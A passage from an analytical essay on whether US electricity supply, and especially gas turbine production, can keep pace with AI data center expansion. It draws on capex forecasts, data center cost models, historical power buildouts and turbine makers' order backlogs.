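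Spending forecasts look similar. Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* shows that analysts expect capital spending by the hyperscalers, the largest cloud and internet companies, to rise from $416 billion in 2025 to $777 billion in 2026 and about $1.1 trillion in 2027, then stay between $1.1 and $1.2 trillion a year through 2030. At $50 billion per gigawatt, spending at that level would pay for 22 to 24 GW a year worldwide. According to Telecompaper's *Hyperscaler capex to exceed USD1.5 tln in 2027*, the research firm TrendForce expects nine American and Chinese companies to spend over $1.5 trillion in 2027, enough for 30 GW.

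These conversions are rough, because some of the money goes to other things or replaces old chips. The plateau after 2027 is also weak evidence that spending will level off. The Next Web (2026) reported that the consensus forecast for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. Analysts whose forecast for the current year changed that much in six months probably can't predict 2030 well.

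### When the money runs short

Nesov argued in 2025 that funding couldn't sustain the growth of AI training systems at its current pace beyond about 2029 unless AI became a transformative commercial success. The cost of the largest system was rising 2.35-fold a year. OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, was going to cost $22–28 billion in 2026. If costs kept rising at the same rate, the largest system would cost $140 billion in 2028, which Nesov considered borderline plausible, and $770 billion in 2030, which companies probably couldn't afford.

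Once spending stops rising, a training system's computing power grows only as fast as chips get cheaper. Nesov estimated that growth at 1.4-fold a year, compared with about 3.55-fold while spending was rising. The 2,000-fold increase that Nesov expected between 2022 and 2028 would then take 22 years to repeat.

Growth in power would slow too, but it could continue even if spending stayed flat. In Nesov's example, an AI company spends $200 billion every two years and gets 5 GW of data centers. About $140 billion goes to computing hardware and $60 billion to everything else, such as buildings, power and cooling. The company has to replace the hardware regularly but can keep the buildings and power equipment, so it can use some of its later spending to expand and might slowly reach 10 GW in the 2030s. Nesov expected many AI companies to go bankrupt during the transition to slower growth, in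 the early 2030s, before investment recovered from a lower base.

The hyperscalers already spend nearly all the cash from their operations on capital projects. Epoch AI found that capital spending at five of them was growing about 70% a year while cash from operations grew 23%, so on trend, spending would overtake cash around the third quarter of 2026. In that quarter, Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta still increased their capital spending by 84% from a year earlier, to over $210 billion, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026).

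From now on, more of the money has to come from lenders. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes how Anthropic's suppliers raised nearly $50 billion of debt for an expansion Anthropic announced when its revenue was under $9 billion a year. A company set up for the purpose borrows about $35 billion, buys more than 1 GW of Google's AI chips and leases them to Anthropic for five years, using the lease payments to repay the lenders. Broadcom, which helps make the chips, has promised to cover much of the loss on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Lenders accepted 5.75% interest on most of the guaranteed debt but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion without a guarantee.

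Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for 2026. Microsoft cut its planned spending for the year by $5 billion because outside suppliers delivered data center capacity late, which points to a shortage of supply rather than money. But Epoch's conclusion doesn't refute Nesov's argument, which places the limit three years later and at a much larger scale. Broadcom and its partners want to extend the same arrangement to more than 20 GW by 2028, which would take about $700 billion for chips alone at the price of the first deal.

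Lenders have also become more nervous. In November 2026 the investment bank Jefferies reported that the extra interest investors demand on corporate debt had risen noticeably, according to 金融界's *杰富瑞：四大科技巨头2027年资本开支一致预期达1.04万亿美元* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. Christopher Wood of Jefferies thinks the spending race may peak in 2026 or at least pause. If lenders did lend less, AI companies would have to slow down well before they ran out of power.

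### Too many power plants or too few

Demand for AI could also fall short of expectations, leaving power companies with plants nobody needs. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity*, the energy efficiency expert Amory Lovins (2025) warned of an "electricity bubble" with hundreds of billions of dollars of overbuilding, and pointed to an earlier one. In 1999 the American coal industry claimed that information technology would need half of the country's electricity by 2020. Top officials believed it, and companies built hundreds of unneeded power plants at great cost to their investors. In 2025, data centers of all kinds used only 4–5% of US electricity.

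Lovins's main argument is that anyone who builds a gas or nuclear plant for an AI data center is betting on decades of rapid growth in AI use. Such a plant takes 20 to 30 years to pay for itself, while the energy needed for each AI task may fall by about 75% a year.

The 75% figure is plausible, since the software gains cited by the IEA and Epoch AI's estimate for chips together come to almost exactly that. But AI's power needs have still doubled each year, which means the amount of AI work, measured the same way, has grown about eightfold a year. Lovins also underestimated how much electricity AI was already using. The paper cites an estimate that AI would account for 11% of data centers' electricity in 2025, whereas the IEA's later figures put AI-focused sites at about 30%. The 1999 forecast failed because it was wrong about how much electricity computers would need. Today's growth appears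 in measured electricity use, though it could still end sooner than power plant owners would like.

McKinsey, by contrast, concluded that power companies run a greater risk of building too little than too much over the next few years. It estimates that the United States has about 40 GW of spare generating capacity and 100 GW of firmly planned additions, and that 50 to 75 GW of old plants will retire by 2030. That leaves 65 to 90 GW to meet about 120 GW of new demand, a gap of 30 to 55 GW. McKinsey also thinks that a slowdown in AI would strand few of the new plants, because they could replace retiring plants or serve other customers.

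Both views could easily be right, because McKinsey's gap is for 2030, while Lovins is worried about whether a plant will still have customers in the 2040s. A shortage could come first and a surplus later. McKinsey's answer about retiring plants is also only a partial one, since 50 to 75 GW of replacements would absorb about two years of building at 30 GW a year. Beyond that, the owners of new plants would need demand to grow, whether from AI or from other customers.

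### Why suppliers expand cautiously

Doubt about future growth is a bigger problem for equipment makers than for AI companies, because most equipment sales depend on data centers adding capacity. If data centers went from adding 30 GW a year to adding 15 GW, their total capacity would still rise, but turbine and transformer makers would lose half their sales to data centers. Replacement orders wouldn't make up much of the difference, because power equipment lasts for decades. If manufacturers had expanded to supply 60 GW a year, three quarters of that capacity would sit idle.

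A new factory therefore makes sense only if the manufacturer expects years of fast growth, not just a lasting market for AI. Many manufacturers are reluctant to bet on that, including turbine makers who remember the bust of the early 2000s. If they plan for 30 GW a year, AI companies can't quickly get 60 GW even if they want it. The manufacturers' caution then contributes to the slowdown they feared.

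Order books and grid requests are not conclusive evidence of how fast supply will grow. McKinsey found that large customers have asked American utilities for nine times as much power as it expects new data centers to need by 2030. Developers often apply to several utilities to see which can serve them first. Even the contracted and high-confidence projects add up to twice McKinsey's forecast. Planned projects also face political uncertainty. *Data center slowdown would raise risks for utility investments* (Wilden, 2026) reports an estimate from the analytics firm Orennia that 191 GW of planned data centers faced new risk after the November 2026 midterm elections.

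Utilities have the same problem as manufacturers, and the credit-rating agencies warned them in 2024 that data centers might use much less power than their developers had announced. Bello (2026), a manager at the power company NextEra, argues in *Not every planned data center is a reliable infrastructure investment* that utilities have to get better at judging which customers will last. One way is to make customers commit money early. Martucci (2026), in *Efforts to curb data center speculation gain ground across the US*, reports that such rules were spreading across the country by September 2026. When American Electric Power's Ohio utility introduced special terms for very large customers, their requests fell from 30 GW to 5.64 GW. A utility or a transformer maker can invest against the smaller figure with more confidence.

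## The case that supply will follow demand

AI companies can afford the commitments that utilities now ask of them, because electricity is a small part of what a data center costs. *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?*, a December 2025 essay by Anson Ho and three colleagues at Epoch AI, argues that power is less of a bottleneck than people think. Ho also co-wrote the argument that lead times will slow AI growth, but the two positions are compatible, since chip factories and cautious investors could delay a project that has all the power it needs.

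Ostrovsky made a similar case in Epoch AI's July 2026 guide, concluding that US electricity supply will "probably" keep up with data centers. American power plants have generated roughly the same amount of electricity for about two decades. Ostrovsky attributes this to flat demand, which gave nobody a reason to build more, rather than to a lost ability to build plants. Now AI companies want more electricity, and anyone who can pay for the chips can probably pay for the power, for example by installing gas turbines as xAI did in Memphis.

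### What a gigawatt costs each year

Epoch AI has modeled a typical American data center with 1 GW of computing equipment, using Nvidia's GB200 servers and power from the grid. It costs $8.5 billion a year. This spreads the price of the servers and buildings over their working lives and includes the cost of financing them. The model assumes that cooling and other overheads add 14% to the electricity the computing equipment uses, that the equipment averages 71% of its capacity, and that power costs 8.34 cents per kilowatt-hour (kWh). The power bill is then

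1 GW × 1.14 × 0.71 × 8,760 hours × 8.34 cents per kWh = $0.59 billion

or 7% of the total. If the price of power doubled, the data center would cost $9.1 billion a year instead of $8.5 billion. The lifespan of the chips matters much more. If the computing equipment lasted only three years, the yearly cost would be about $13 billion.

Some estimates of the power bill are higher. Foxconn, a Taiwanese company that builds AI servers, expects a one-gigawatt data center with Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips to cost up to $47 billion and use $1.3 billion of electricity a year, according to Wccftech's *Foxconn Pegs NVIDIA Vera Rubin AI Datacenter at $47 Billion Per Gigawatt*. Foxconn puts hardware depreciation at six times the power bill. The research firm Bernstein also estimates the power bill at $1.3 billion, according to *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost*. That is the cost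 of running a full gigawatt nonstop at 15 cents per kWh, a high price for such a large customer.

| Yearly cost of 1 GW | Epoch AI's model | Foxconn's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Chips, buildings and other costs | $7.9 billion | $7.8 billion (hardware depreciation only) |
| Power | $0.6 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Total | $8.5 billion | $9.1 billion |
| Power's share | 7% | 14% |
| Total if the power price doubles | $9.1 billion | $10.4 billion |

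Foxconn's figures leave out financing, so 14% is probably too high.

A company that rents out AI chips could pay an estimated 30–58 cents per kWh for electricity and still break even. That is roughly three and a half to seven times what it pays now; American households pay about 16 cents. *How AI Labs Are Solving the Power Crisis* (Pandey, Eliahou Ontiveros and Patel, 2025), a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that such a company can earn $10–12 billion per gigawatt a year, which leaves a profit of $1.5–3.5 billion after subtracting Epoch AI's cost figures.

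Companies that sell their own AI models might be able to pay far more. *SpaceX 10GW in 2027* (Eliahou Ontiveros, Knuhtsen and Nanos, 2026) estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic could each earn over $100 billion per gigawatt a year. But this assumes the chips only serve paying customers, and both companies also need a lot of computing for research and training.

AI companies could therefore outbid almost anyone for electricity. Even if nobody builds a power plant, they can buy electricity that others would have used. But they can't grow that way for long, because regulators, who approve most of what households pay, are unlikely to let households go short of electricity to supply a data center. For AI's electricity supply to keep growing through the 2030s, the high bids have to lead to new plants.

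### What a year of waiting costs

An idle data center costs almost as much as a busy one. If a company has installed 1 GW of chips and then waits a year for a grid connection, it saves the $0.6 billion power bill but still bears $7.9 billion in other costs, enough to buy power for 13 years. Paying triple the usual price for power for five years would cost an extra $5.9 billion, which would be worthwhile if it got the chips running a year earlier. Latitude Media reports that owners need their chips working immediately to start recovering the cost.

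This probably exaggerates the cost of delay, because a careful company arranges for the chips to arrive when the power does. A late connection then costs it a year's profit, or $1.5–3.5 billion on the figures above. Paying triple for five years would no longer make sense, and paying double (an extra $3 billion) would make sense only near the top of that range.

Those profits are based on ordinary rental prices, but companies have been paying much more for computing they can have soon. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues put the ordinary cost of renting a gigawatt of chips at about $12 billion a year, but report prices of up to $50 billion for large amounts at short notice. The $38 billion difference is over 60 times the yearly power bill. The customer is paying for chips and a finished building as well as power, so the difference doesn't measure the value of electricity alone, but it does suggest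 that the price of power is a minor concern for a company in a hurry.

Developers' purchases also suggest that supply will follow demand. According to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026), xAI's Memphis site could reportedly draw only 8 MW from the grid when it opened in 2024, so the company installed 422 MW of gas turbines. According to Cleanview's *Bypassing the Grid*, another developer couldn't get enough conventional turbines, so it placed a $1.25 billion order with Boom Supersonic, an aircraft company that had never sold a power generation product. Large, cautious companies have followed, with Microsoft signing contracts for more than 5 GW of on-site generation in 2026, SemiAnalysis reports. Power from this equipment often costs much more than grid power, but building the plant costs only around $2 billion per gigawatt, a small sum next to Foxconn's $47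 billion.

### Did supply stay flat because demand did?

Ostrovsky's main evidence is the price of electricity, which has barely changed since the early 2000s after inflation. If Americans had wanted more power than the industry could supply, the price should have risen. I think the price is much weaker evidence that the industry can start growing again quickly. During twenty years of flat demand, turbine factories, construction crews and utility planning departments had little reason to expand, and that would not affect the price until somebody needed the extra capacity.

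Texas offers a more direct test, because independent developers there respond to market prices and can connect to the grid faster than in other regions. Between December 2020 and September 2025, record solar output on the ERCOT grid rose from 4 to 29.8 GW. The added solar made power much cheaper at midday than in the evening, and developers responded by building batteries, which grew from almost nothing in 2020 to 8.6 GW by October 2025. At a capacity factor of 25%, the added solar supplies an average of about 6.5 GW, or 1.4 GW for each year of building. That is quick for one state, but a single large AI campus could use a full year's additions.

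Prices worked less well in PJM. Suppliers there paid $14.7 billion in the 2025 auction for future generating capacity, up from $2.2 billion the year before. That increase gave developers a strong incentive to build power plants, but many gigawatts of renewable projects had been waiting in PJM's interconnection queue for five years or more. Works in Progress reports that the auction would have cost 63% less if 30% of them had been connected. Developers had already proposed these plants, so offering more money did little to speed up their connection.

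### How fast countries have built power plants before

Past buildouts show how much new supply an industry can deliver when there is demand for it. The table shows estimates of the average output that each year's new plants could supply, because capacity factors differ so much between types of plant. The estimates use 80% of nameplate capacity for coal, gas and nuclear plants, which is about what they can sustain when customers want all their power, and 16% for Chinese wind and solar combined. Figures for the older buildouts are rounded.

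| Buildout | Added per year | Possible average output | Share of the country's average use | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, early 1970s | About 30 GW | 24 GW | 12% | Higher costs, then slower demand |
| US gas boom, 1999–2004 | About 33 GW (nearly 60 GW in 2002) | 26 GW (47 GW in 2002) | 6% (11% in 2002) | Too many plants |
| French nuclear power, 1980s | About 4 GW | 3 GW | 11% | Demand below forecasts |
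| China, 2024 | 429 GW | 110 GW | 10% | Still going |
| United States, 2025 | 53 GW, including batteries | 10–15 GW | 2–3% | Still going |

American electricity use last grew by 5% a year or more between the 1950s and the 1970s, as households bought air conditioners, refrigerators and washing machines. This growth caused shortages. Works in Progress traces the idea of energy conservation to the late 1960s, when the grid first ran into resource constraints, and by 1973 the National Christmas Tree had only one light. Fuel and borrowing costs then rose, customers used less electricity than utilities had forecast, and utilities canceled many of the plants they had ordered.

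The gas boom is the closest match to what AI companies need now, because private developers paid for most of it and built quickly. They added roughly 10 GW in 1999 and nearly 60 GW in 2002. They also built far more than anyone needed. Power prices fell, several developers went bankrupt, and turbine orders collapsed. This was part of the overbuilding that Lovins cites as a warning.

France decided on its nuclear program in 1974, after the oil crisis. Reactors started coming online in large numbers around 1980, and the state utility then added about 4 GW a year for a decade. By the late 1980s it had more reactors than French customers needed, and it slowed construction.

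China's recent additions are much larger in absolute terms. The country connected 429 GW in 2024, 83% of it wind and solar and 54 GW of it coal and gas, according to the Delaware Valley Journal. *The Mirror Scarcity* (2026) cites a lower IEA figure of 370 GW and puts China's total capacity at about 3,400 GW. Tech Trenches' *China Built the Grid Under the AI War* reports that China added 434 GW of wind and solar in 2025, while the United States added 53 GW of large-scale generation and storage of all kinds.

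China's lead is still large after converting capacity to average output, but the numbers are less startling. At an assumed capacity factor of 16%, the 356 GW of wind and solar from 2024 would average about 57 GW. Adding the coal and gas plants at 80% of capacity and the remaining 19 GW at about half brings the total to 110 GW. If wind and solar averaged 20% instead, the total would be about 124 GW.

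China also builds more than it immediately needs. In an interview for *AI experts return from China stunned* (Roytburg, 2025), David Fishman, an expert on Chinese electricity, said that the country's demand grows each year by more than Germany's total consumption. Germany uses about 500 TWh a year, an average of 57 GW, so the plants China built in 2024 could supply nearly twice that growth. Fishman put China's reserve margin at 80–100% or more, compared with about 15% on American regional grids. If his figure counts solar and wind at nameplate capacity, the gap in firm capacity must be smaller. Even so, China seems to have room for AI data centers, which Fishman described as a convenient way to "soak up oversupply". A translated Chinese analysis published by Ma (2025) similarly concluded that power is the bottleneck in the United States but not in China.

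The three finished buildouts ended when demand or money fell short, not because the industry had reached its physical limit, which is what we would expect if Ostrovsky is right. At its fastest, each of the four buildouts added the equivalent of 10–12% of the country's average electricity use in a year. For the United States today, 10% would be nearly 50 GW of average output. If AI data centers got all of it and used 70% of their capacity, it would support about 70 GW of new sites a year, more than twice McKinsey's estimate of the current rate of construction.

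However, the precedents don't suggest that AI data centers can keep growing at their past rate. *AI is going to run out of power* (Horton, 2026) starts from a projection of 50 GW of American AI data centers in 2030 and calculates that the same growth rate would require 500 GW by 2035. The US would have to add an average of 90 GW a year, and around 185 GW in the last year alone. At 70% utilization, the data centers added in that last year would use about 130 GW, over a quarter of current US electricity use. No country in the table added more than about 12% of its own electricity use in a year, even counting every new plant.

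To add 50 GW of average output a year, the United States would have to build three to five times as fast as it did in 2025. Much of the 53 GW of capacity it added that year was solar panels and batteries, and batteries only store power that other plants produce.

### What money can't buy right away

Horton, who worked on energy policy in the British government for eight years, argues from that experience that building infrastructure at short notice is very hard. AI companies that want to keep growing into the 2030s would have to invest much more in energy now. In *Power is probably the forever bottleneck*, Mills (2026) reports a gloomier view from Goldman Sachs. A permanent bottleneck would not necessarily stop growth, but it would mean AI companies get less power than they are willing to pay for.

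However, a high bid can move one company up the queue for turbines without shortening the queue. xAI got its first turbines quickly by renting existing machines. A few companies can do that, but the whole industry can't add another 50 GW that way. It needs new turbines, and Pandey and colleagues identify the blades and cores as the parts in shortest supply. The blades have to survive extreme heat, so manufacturers make them from single crystals of nickel alloy with small amounts of metals such as rhenium and yttrium, and China controls exports of yttrium. A buyer who offers double the price for a turbine gives the manufacturer a reason to expand, but making more blades takes time.

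Labor is probably an easier problem. The United States has about 800,000 electricians and 8 million construction workers, and Dwarkesh Podcast's *Thoughts on the AI buildout* suggests that high salaries could draw enough of them to data centers over the next few years. This seems plausible for general construction workers, but less so for specialists such as high-voltage electricians, who take years to train. The same workers also build the power lines and factories that a larger electricity supply requires.

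Paying more can only partly shorten the wait for permits. Pandey and colleagues report that an air permit for on-site generation can take a year or more, even in Texas. When Tennessee couldn't issue a permit on time, xAI put its plant just across the border in Mississippi. The National Center for Energy Analytics' *The Rise of AI* concludes that the country is technically able to build the gas wells, pipelines and power plants that data centers need, and that the main obstacles are institutional and regulatory. If so, changing the rules could speed up construction more than higher prices would.

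The gas boom is the strongest precedent against this objection, because private investors increased yearly capacity additions about sixfold in three years. But conditions were easier then. The median power plant that opened in 2005 had waited less than 20 months for its grid connection, compared with 55 months for one that opened in 2023. Turbine makers were also more willing to expand.

France and China support the objection more than they refute it. Both built very fast, but only after the state had committed to it years earlier. France's first big wave of reactors came about six years after the decision to build them. Fishman attributes China's surplus to decades of deliberate overbuilding, in which the state paid for projects before anyone needed them and accepted that some would fail. American investors, by contrast, usually want their money back within three to five years, which is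 too soon for a plant that can take a decade to build and pay off. A hyperscaler could solve this by guaranteeing the plant's income for 20 years, but it would then be making the long bet on AI demand that Lovins warned about.

If American supply lags demand by three to six years, as supply did in the gas boom and the French program, the large orders of 2025 and 2026 would produce most of their power between 2028 and 2032. That timing fits a temporary shortage better than a lasting one. It depends on the public allowing the construction, which was easier to secure for the earlier programs. The French government started its reactors with little public debate, and American utilities in the 1960s were bringing people air conditioning. A former congressman quoted in *14 Ways of Looking at AI* pointed out that Americans would now have to accept perhaps a trillion dollars of grid spending, or a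 nuclear plant nearby, for a technology that many expect to take their jobs.

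## Whether gas turbine factories can expand fast enough

Natural gas is the main fuel for the large power plants that American developers want to build for AI. GE Vernova in the United States, Siemens Energy in Germany and Mitsubishi Power in Japan make most of the world's large gas turbines. Buyers have already claimed much of what these companies can produce before 2031. All three are expanding, but more slowly than orders are growing.

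### How a gas turbine works

A gas turbine is essentially a jet engine that turns a generator instead of pushing an aircraft. A compressor squeezes air to 20 or more times normal pressure, and burners mix in natural gas and ignite the mixture. The hot gas then expands through rows of blades, which spin a shaft. More than half of the shaft's power drives the compressor, and the rest drives the generator. The heavy-duty turbines in large power plants weigh hundreds of tons, and the biggest American models produce around 400 MW each.

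On its own, a large turbine converts about 40% of the fuel's energy into electricity. The exhaust leaves at over 600°C, and a combined-cycle plant uses this heat to boil water and drive a second turbine with the steam. If the steam equipment recovers 35% of the energy the gas turbine wasted, the plant's efficiency is

40% + 35% × 60% = 61%

so the plant generates about half as much electricity again from the same fuel. The steam equipment also makes the plant slower to build, and many buyers are in a hurry. Siemens Energy told investors in June 2026 that speed is "currently more critical than efficiency", according to S&P Global's *Siemens Energy lifts global gas turbine outlook on data center demand* (2026).

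The hardest parts to make are the blades and the vanes, the fixed parts that steer gas onto the blades. In the newest turbines the gas reaches about 1,600°C, above the metal's melting point. The parts don't melt because cool air flows through narrow channels inside them and a ceramic coating protects the surface. Foundries form the channels by pouring the alloy around a ceramic core, then dissolving the core. Few foundries can do this reliably, and they also supply jet engine makers. Blades also wear out, so some castings go to existing turbines instead of new ones.

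The rotor needs large steel or nickel-alloy forgings, which only a few companies have the presses to make. The research firm Wood Mackenzie expects shortages of specialized labor and components to keep limiting output despite heavy spending by turbine makers, according to Energy Central's *Gas turbine prices soar 195% as market faces supply-demand crisis*. Javier Cavada, who runs Mitsubishi Power's business in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, likewise blamed the capacity of the whole supply chain in S&P Global's *Mitsubishi Power gas turbine orders stretch to 2030 amid AI, security demand* (2026). A turbine maker that doubles its assembly lines will therefore produce few extra turbines unless its foundries and forges also expand.

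### Firm orders and slot reservations

A firm order is a contract to buy particular turbines, and the buyer usually pays in installments as the manufacturer builds them. With a slot reservation, the buyer pays to hold a place in the production schedule before placing a firm order. A developer might reserve a slot while still looking for a site or a customer. If the project fails, the developer typically loses its fee, and the manufacturer can sell the slot to someone else.

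Turbomachinery Magazine's *GE Vernova's Gas Turbine Backlog Hits 116 GW* (2026) divides the company's best-known backlog figure, 116 GW at the end of June 2026, into 53 GW of firm orders and 63 GW of reservations. Siemens Energy's backlog on the same date was 69 GW (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*), which appears to cover only orders. If so, Siemens Energy has more firm orders than GE Vernova. It expected its total including reservations to reach 90–100 GW by the end of September. Jaffe (2026) puts Mitsubishi's backlog of large turbines at 35 GW.

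| | GE Vernova | Siemens Energy | Mitsubishi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm orders, mid-2026 | 53 GW | 69 GW | 35 GW (large turbines) |
| Orders and reservations | 116 GW in June; at least 130 GW expected by December | 90–100 GW expected by September | No figure |
| Shipped, April–June 2026 | 3 GW | 6 GW | No figure |
| Delivery dates now on offer | 2031 | 2029–2030, filling quickly | 2031–2034 |

GE Vernova reported that its gas turbine order backlog and reservations rose from 62 to 83 GW in the last quarter of 2025. They had reached 100 GW by the end of March 2026 (Levin, 2026, *GE Vernova's Global Natural Gas Turbine Reservations and Order Backlog Grows*). The company had started 2026 expecting to end the year at about 100 GW, but by October it expected at least 130 GW (ServerNews, 2026, *Портфолио заказаов GE Vernova достигло $197 млрд*).

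GE Vernova's new agreements have since slowed to an estimated 12 GW in the third quarter of 2026. The company signed 52 GW in the first nine months, including 20 GW in the second quarter. It must have signed about as much in the first quarter, because its total under agreement rose by 17 GW in that quarter even after shipments. The Industrial Info Resources headline *GE Vernova Touts Strong, if Slower, Gas Turbine Orders* is consistent with a third-quarter slowdown. But 12 GW is still more than twice what the company plans to build in a quarter, so the queue keeps getting longer.

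### How long 116 GW takes to deliver

GE Vernova planned to reach an annual rate of 20 GW in the third quarter of 2026, then 24 GW in 2028 and 30 GW in 2030. The table uses values in between for 2027 and 2029.

| Period | Output | Left of the 116 GW |
|---|---|---|
| July–December 2026 | 10 GW | 106 GW |
| 2027 | 22 GW | 84 GW |
| 2028 | 24 GW | 60 GW |
| 2029 | 27 GW | 33 GW |
| 2030 | 30 GW | 3 GW |
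| Early 2031 | 3 GW | 0 |

This matches what the company tells customers. *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW* (Martucci, 2026) reports that in July the company was taking reservations for delivery in 2031. If the backlog reaches 130 GW in December, filling it on the same schedule would take until late 2031. If output stays at 20 GW a year, filling the original 116 GW would take until the spring of 2032.

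The plan for 20 GW a year requires 5 GW a quarter, but GE Vernova shipped only 3 GW in the second quarter of 2026. The company forecast shipments in the "high teens" of gigawatts for 2026, according to Reportify's *GE Vernova Q4 Earnings Call Highlights*. To meet that forecast, it would have to ship much more per quarter in the second half of the year than it did in the second quarter.

The queue could also turn out shorter, because some reservations may fall through. The 53 GW of firm orders would keep the factories busy only until late 2028 if GE Vernova delivered them first. If a quarter of the reservations fell through and nobody else took the slots, the queue would be about six months shorter, but at the moment other buyers probably would take them.

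Siemens Energy would need just under three years to work through 69 GW at its recent rate of 6 GW a quarter. Penrod reports lead times of three years or more. Mitsubishi quotes five years or more, up from two years just after the pandemic.

### How much could reach American data centers

These factories supply the whole world. Wood Mackenzie puts global manufacturing capacity at 60–70 GW a year, well below the 110 GW of orders it counted in late 2025. Siemens Energy expects a market of 110–120 GW a year in the coming years. That is probably a forecast of demand, since the factories' capacity would have to grow by about three quarters to deliver it.

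Data centers account for roughly a third of this demand. Siemens Energy estimates that 70–80 GW a year would sell without them, largely because countries are replacing coal with gas. The remaining 40 GW or so is for data centers and AI. Hyperscalers held about a third of GE Vernova's paid reservations in October 2025, according to Particle News' *GE Vernova beats on revenue, reaffirms outlook*. ServerNews reports that a year later data center operators made up 20% of the company's roughly 100 gas customers, though this is a share of customers rather than gigawatts. Data centers' true share may be higher because utilities also buy turbines to serve them.

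AI data centers compete with other large buyers for gas turbines. Cavada said that Saudi Arabia orders more gas turbines than any country except the United States, partly so that it can export the oil it now burns for electricity. China is the third large market. Germany planned to seek bids for 9 GW of new gas plants in late 2026.

If world gas turbine output rises by half, as GE Vernova's would between 2026 and 2030, factories would make about 100 GW of turbines a year between 2030 and 2035. Data centers' share of that output would depend on which buyers are served first. Other buyers might take the 75 GW a year they want and leave the rest to data centers, or data centers might keep their one-third share by paying more. To estimate the American portion, we assume that three quarters of the turbines for data centers go to the United States, where most AI computing is.

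| World output per year | US data centers, if others take 75 GW first | US data centers, if data centers take a third |
|---|---|---|
| 80 GW | 4 GW | 20 GW |
| 100 GW | 19 GW | 25 GW |
| 120 GW | 34 GW | 30 GW |

If other buyers are served first, a 25% increase in world output, from 80 to 100 GW, would give American data centers five times as many turbines, which would make factory expansion very valuable to AI companies. But the 4 GW case is unlikely, because AI companies can outbid almost anyone. At Wood Mackenzie's projected price for 2027, the turbines for a gigawatt of capacity will cost about $600 million, a little more than 1% of Foxconn's figure of $47 billion for a gigawatt data center. A utility whose customers already complain about their bills is more likely than an AI company to delay its purchase.

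A reasonable middle estimate is therefore 20 to 25 GW a year, or 120 to 150 GW over the six years. If gas plants sustain 80% of their nameplate capacity and data centers use 70% of theirs, each year's turbines could supply 23 to 29 GW of new data centers. In McKinsey's middle scenario, the computing equipment in American data centers grows by about 28 GW a year in the early 2030s, while BloombergNEF expects about 15 GW of added data center capacity. Gas alone could nearly meet McKinsey's forecast and would exceed BloombergNEF's. It would cover only about a quarter of the 90 GW a year in Horton's calculation, which assumes that AI keeps growing at its earlier rate.

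The estimate could be too low if the manufacturers' figures count only the gas turbines, since combined-cycle plants would yield up to 50% more power. It could be too high because a turbine that leaves the factory in 2035 may not run until 2036 or 2037, and a site without a grid connection needs spare machines. Wood Mackenzie also expects developers, apparently American ones, to secure equipment for only 63 GW of new gas plants through 2030. If that covers five years, it is about 13 GW a year for all customers, so 20 to 25 GW a year for data centers alone would be a large increase.

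### Why manufacturers are careful

Turbine makers have expanded for a boom before and regretted it. During the American gas boom that started in 1999, developers ordered turbines in bulk, sometimes before they had a site. Enron, an energy trading company, collapsed at the end of 2001, and lenders became much less willing to finance independent power companies. Developers canceled orders or tried to resell turbines they no longer needed, and two of the larger developers, Mirant and Calpine, went bankrupt in 2003 and 2005. Manufacturers were left with much more factory capacity than they needed.

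Demand was weak again in the late 2010s. General Electric, then GE Vernova's parent company, announced 12,000 job cuts in its power division in December 2017. According to Turbomachinery Magazine, the industry had too much capacity for much of the past decade. Cavada puts average world demand in the ten years before the pandemic at 30 GW a year. If manufacturers expanded to 100 GW a year and demand then fell back to that level, 70% of their capacity would be idle.

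GE Vernova has so far expanded mainly by adding machines to existing plants. It had installed about 325 by mid-2026 and expected to reach 400 by the end of the year. Its chief executive, Scott Strazik, has said that much of the capacity for the 30 GW target will also fit within its current sites. Energy Central's *GE Vernova expects to end 2025 with an 80-GW gas turbine backlog* reports that the company was dividing earlier additions between France and South Carolina. Adding machines is quicker and cheaper than building new factories, and the company loses less if demand falls. Its reliance on existing plants also suggests that output can't keep rising by half every few years without new buildings.

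The manufacturers could afford to expand turbine production faster. Siemens Energy almost doubled its free cash flow before tax to €8.8 billion in the year to September 2026 and announced an additional share buyback of up to €9 billion, according to Windkraft-Journal's *Alle Finanzziele erreicht* (2026). GE Vernova had $13.1 billion in cash in June, after returning more money to shareholders in half a year than in all of 2025. It is also buying Trench, which makes parts for high-voltage grids, for a reported $9 billion. The companies may be holding back because they think extra factories wouldn't be profitable, or that suppliers couldn't provide enough parts.

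Manufacturers also profit from the shortage. ServerNews reports that GE Vernova's average turbine price per kilowatt will be nearly 50% higher in 2026 than in 2025. *AI Data Centers Have Driven Gas Turbine Prices Up 50%* (Ehsan, 2026) links the increase to buyers reserving factory slots years ahead. A manufacturer that raises output too quickly could lose some of this pricing power, even if demand stays strong.

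### What could speed up expansion

Higher prices give manufacturers a reason to expand. Wood Mackenzie expects turbines to cost $600 per kilowatt by 2027, up 195% from 2019, which implies a 2019 price of about $200. A new production line that would have lost money at the 2019 price could pay for itself in a few years at the new one. In December 2025, GE Vernova planned to produce 24 GW of turbines a year by 2028. In July 2026, after its orders and reservations had grown by tens of gigawatts, it raised its target to 30 GW a year by 2030. The company has responded to demand, but the additional turbines will take several years to appear.

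Prepayment would help more if buyers committed for longer. A reservation fee covers a single place in the queue and gives the manufacturer little protection against a collapse in demand in the 2030s. Firm orders protect it more, and Siemens Energy tries to convert reservations into firm orders within 6 to 12 months on average. A hyperscaler could offer still more protection by paying for part of a new factory or promising to buy a fixed number of turbines every year until 2040. The manufacturer would then no longer bear most of the risk that ruined the last expansion. Foundries and forges would need similar promises, because a turbine maker with a long order book doesn't have to buy castings from any one supplier.

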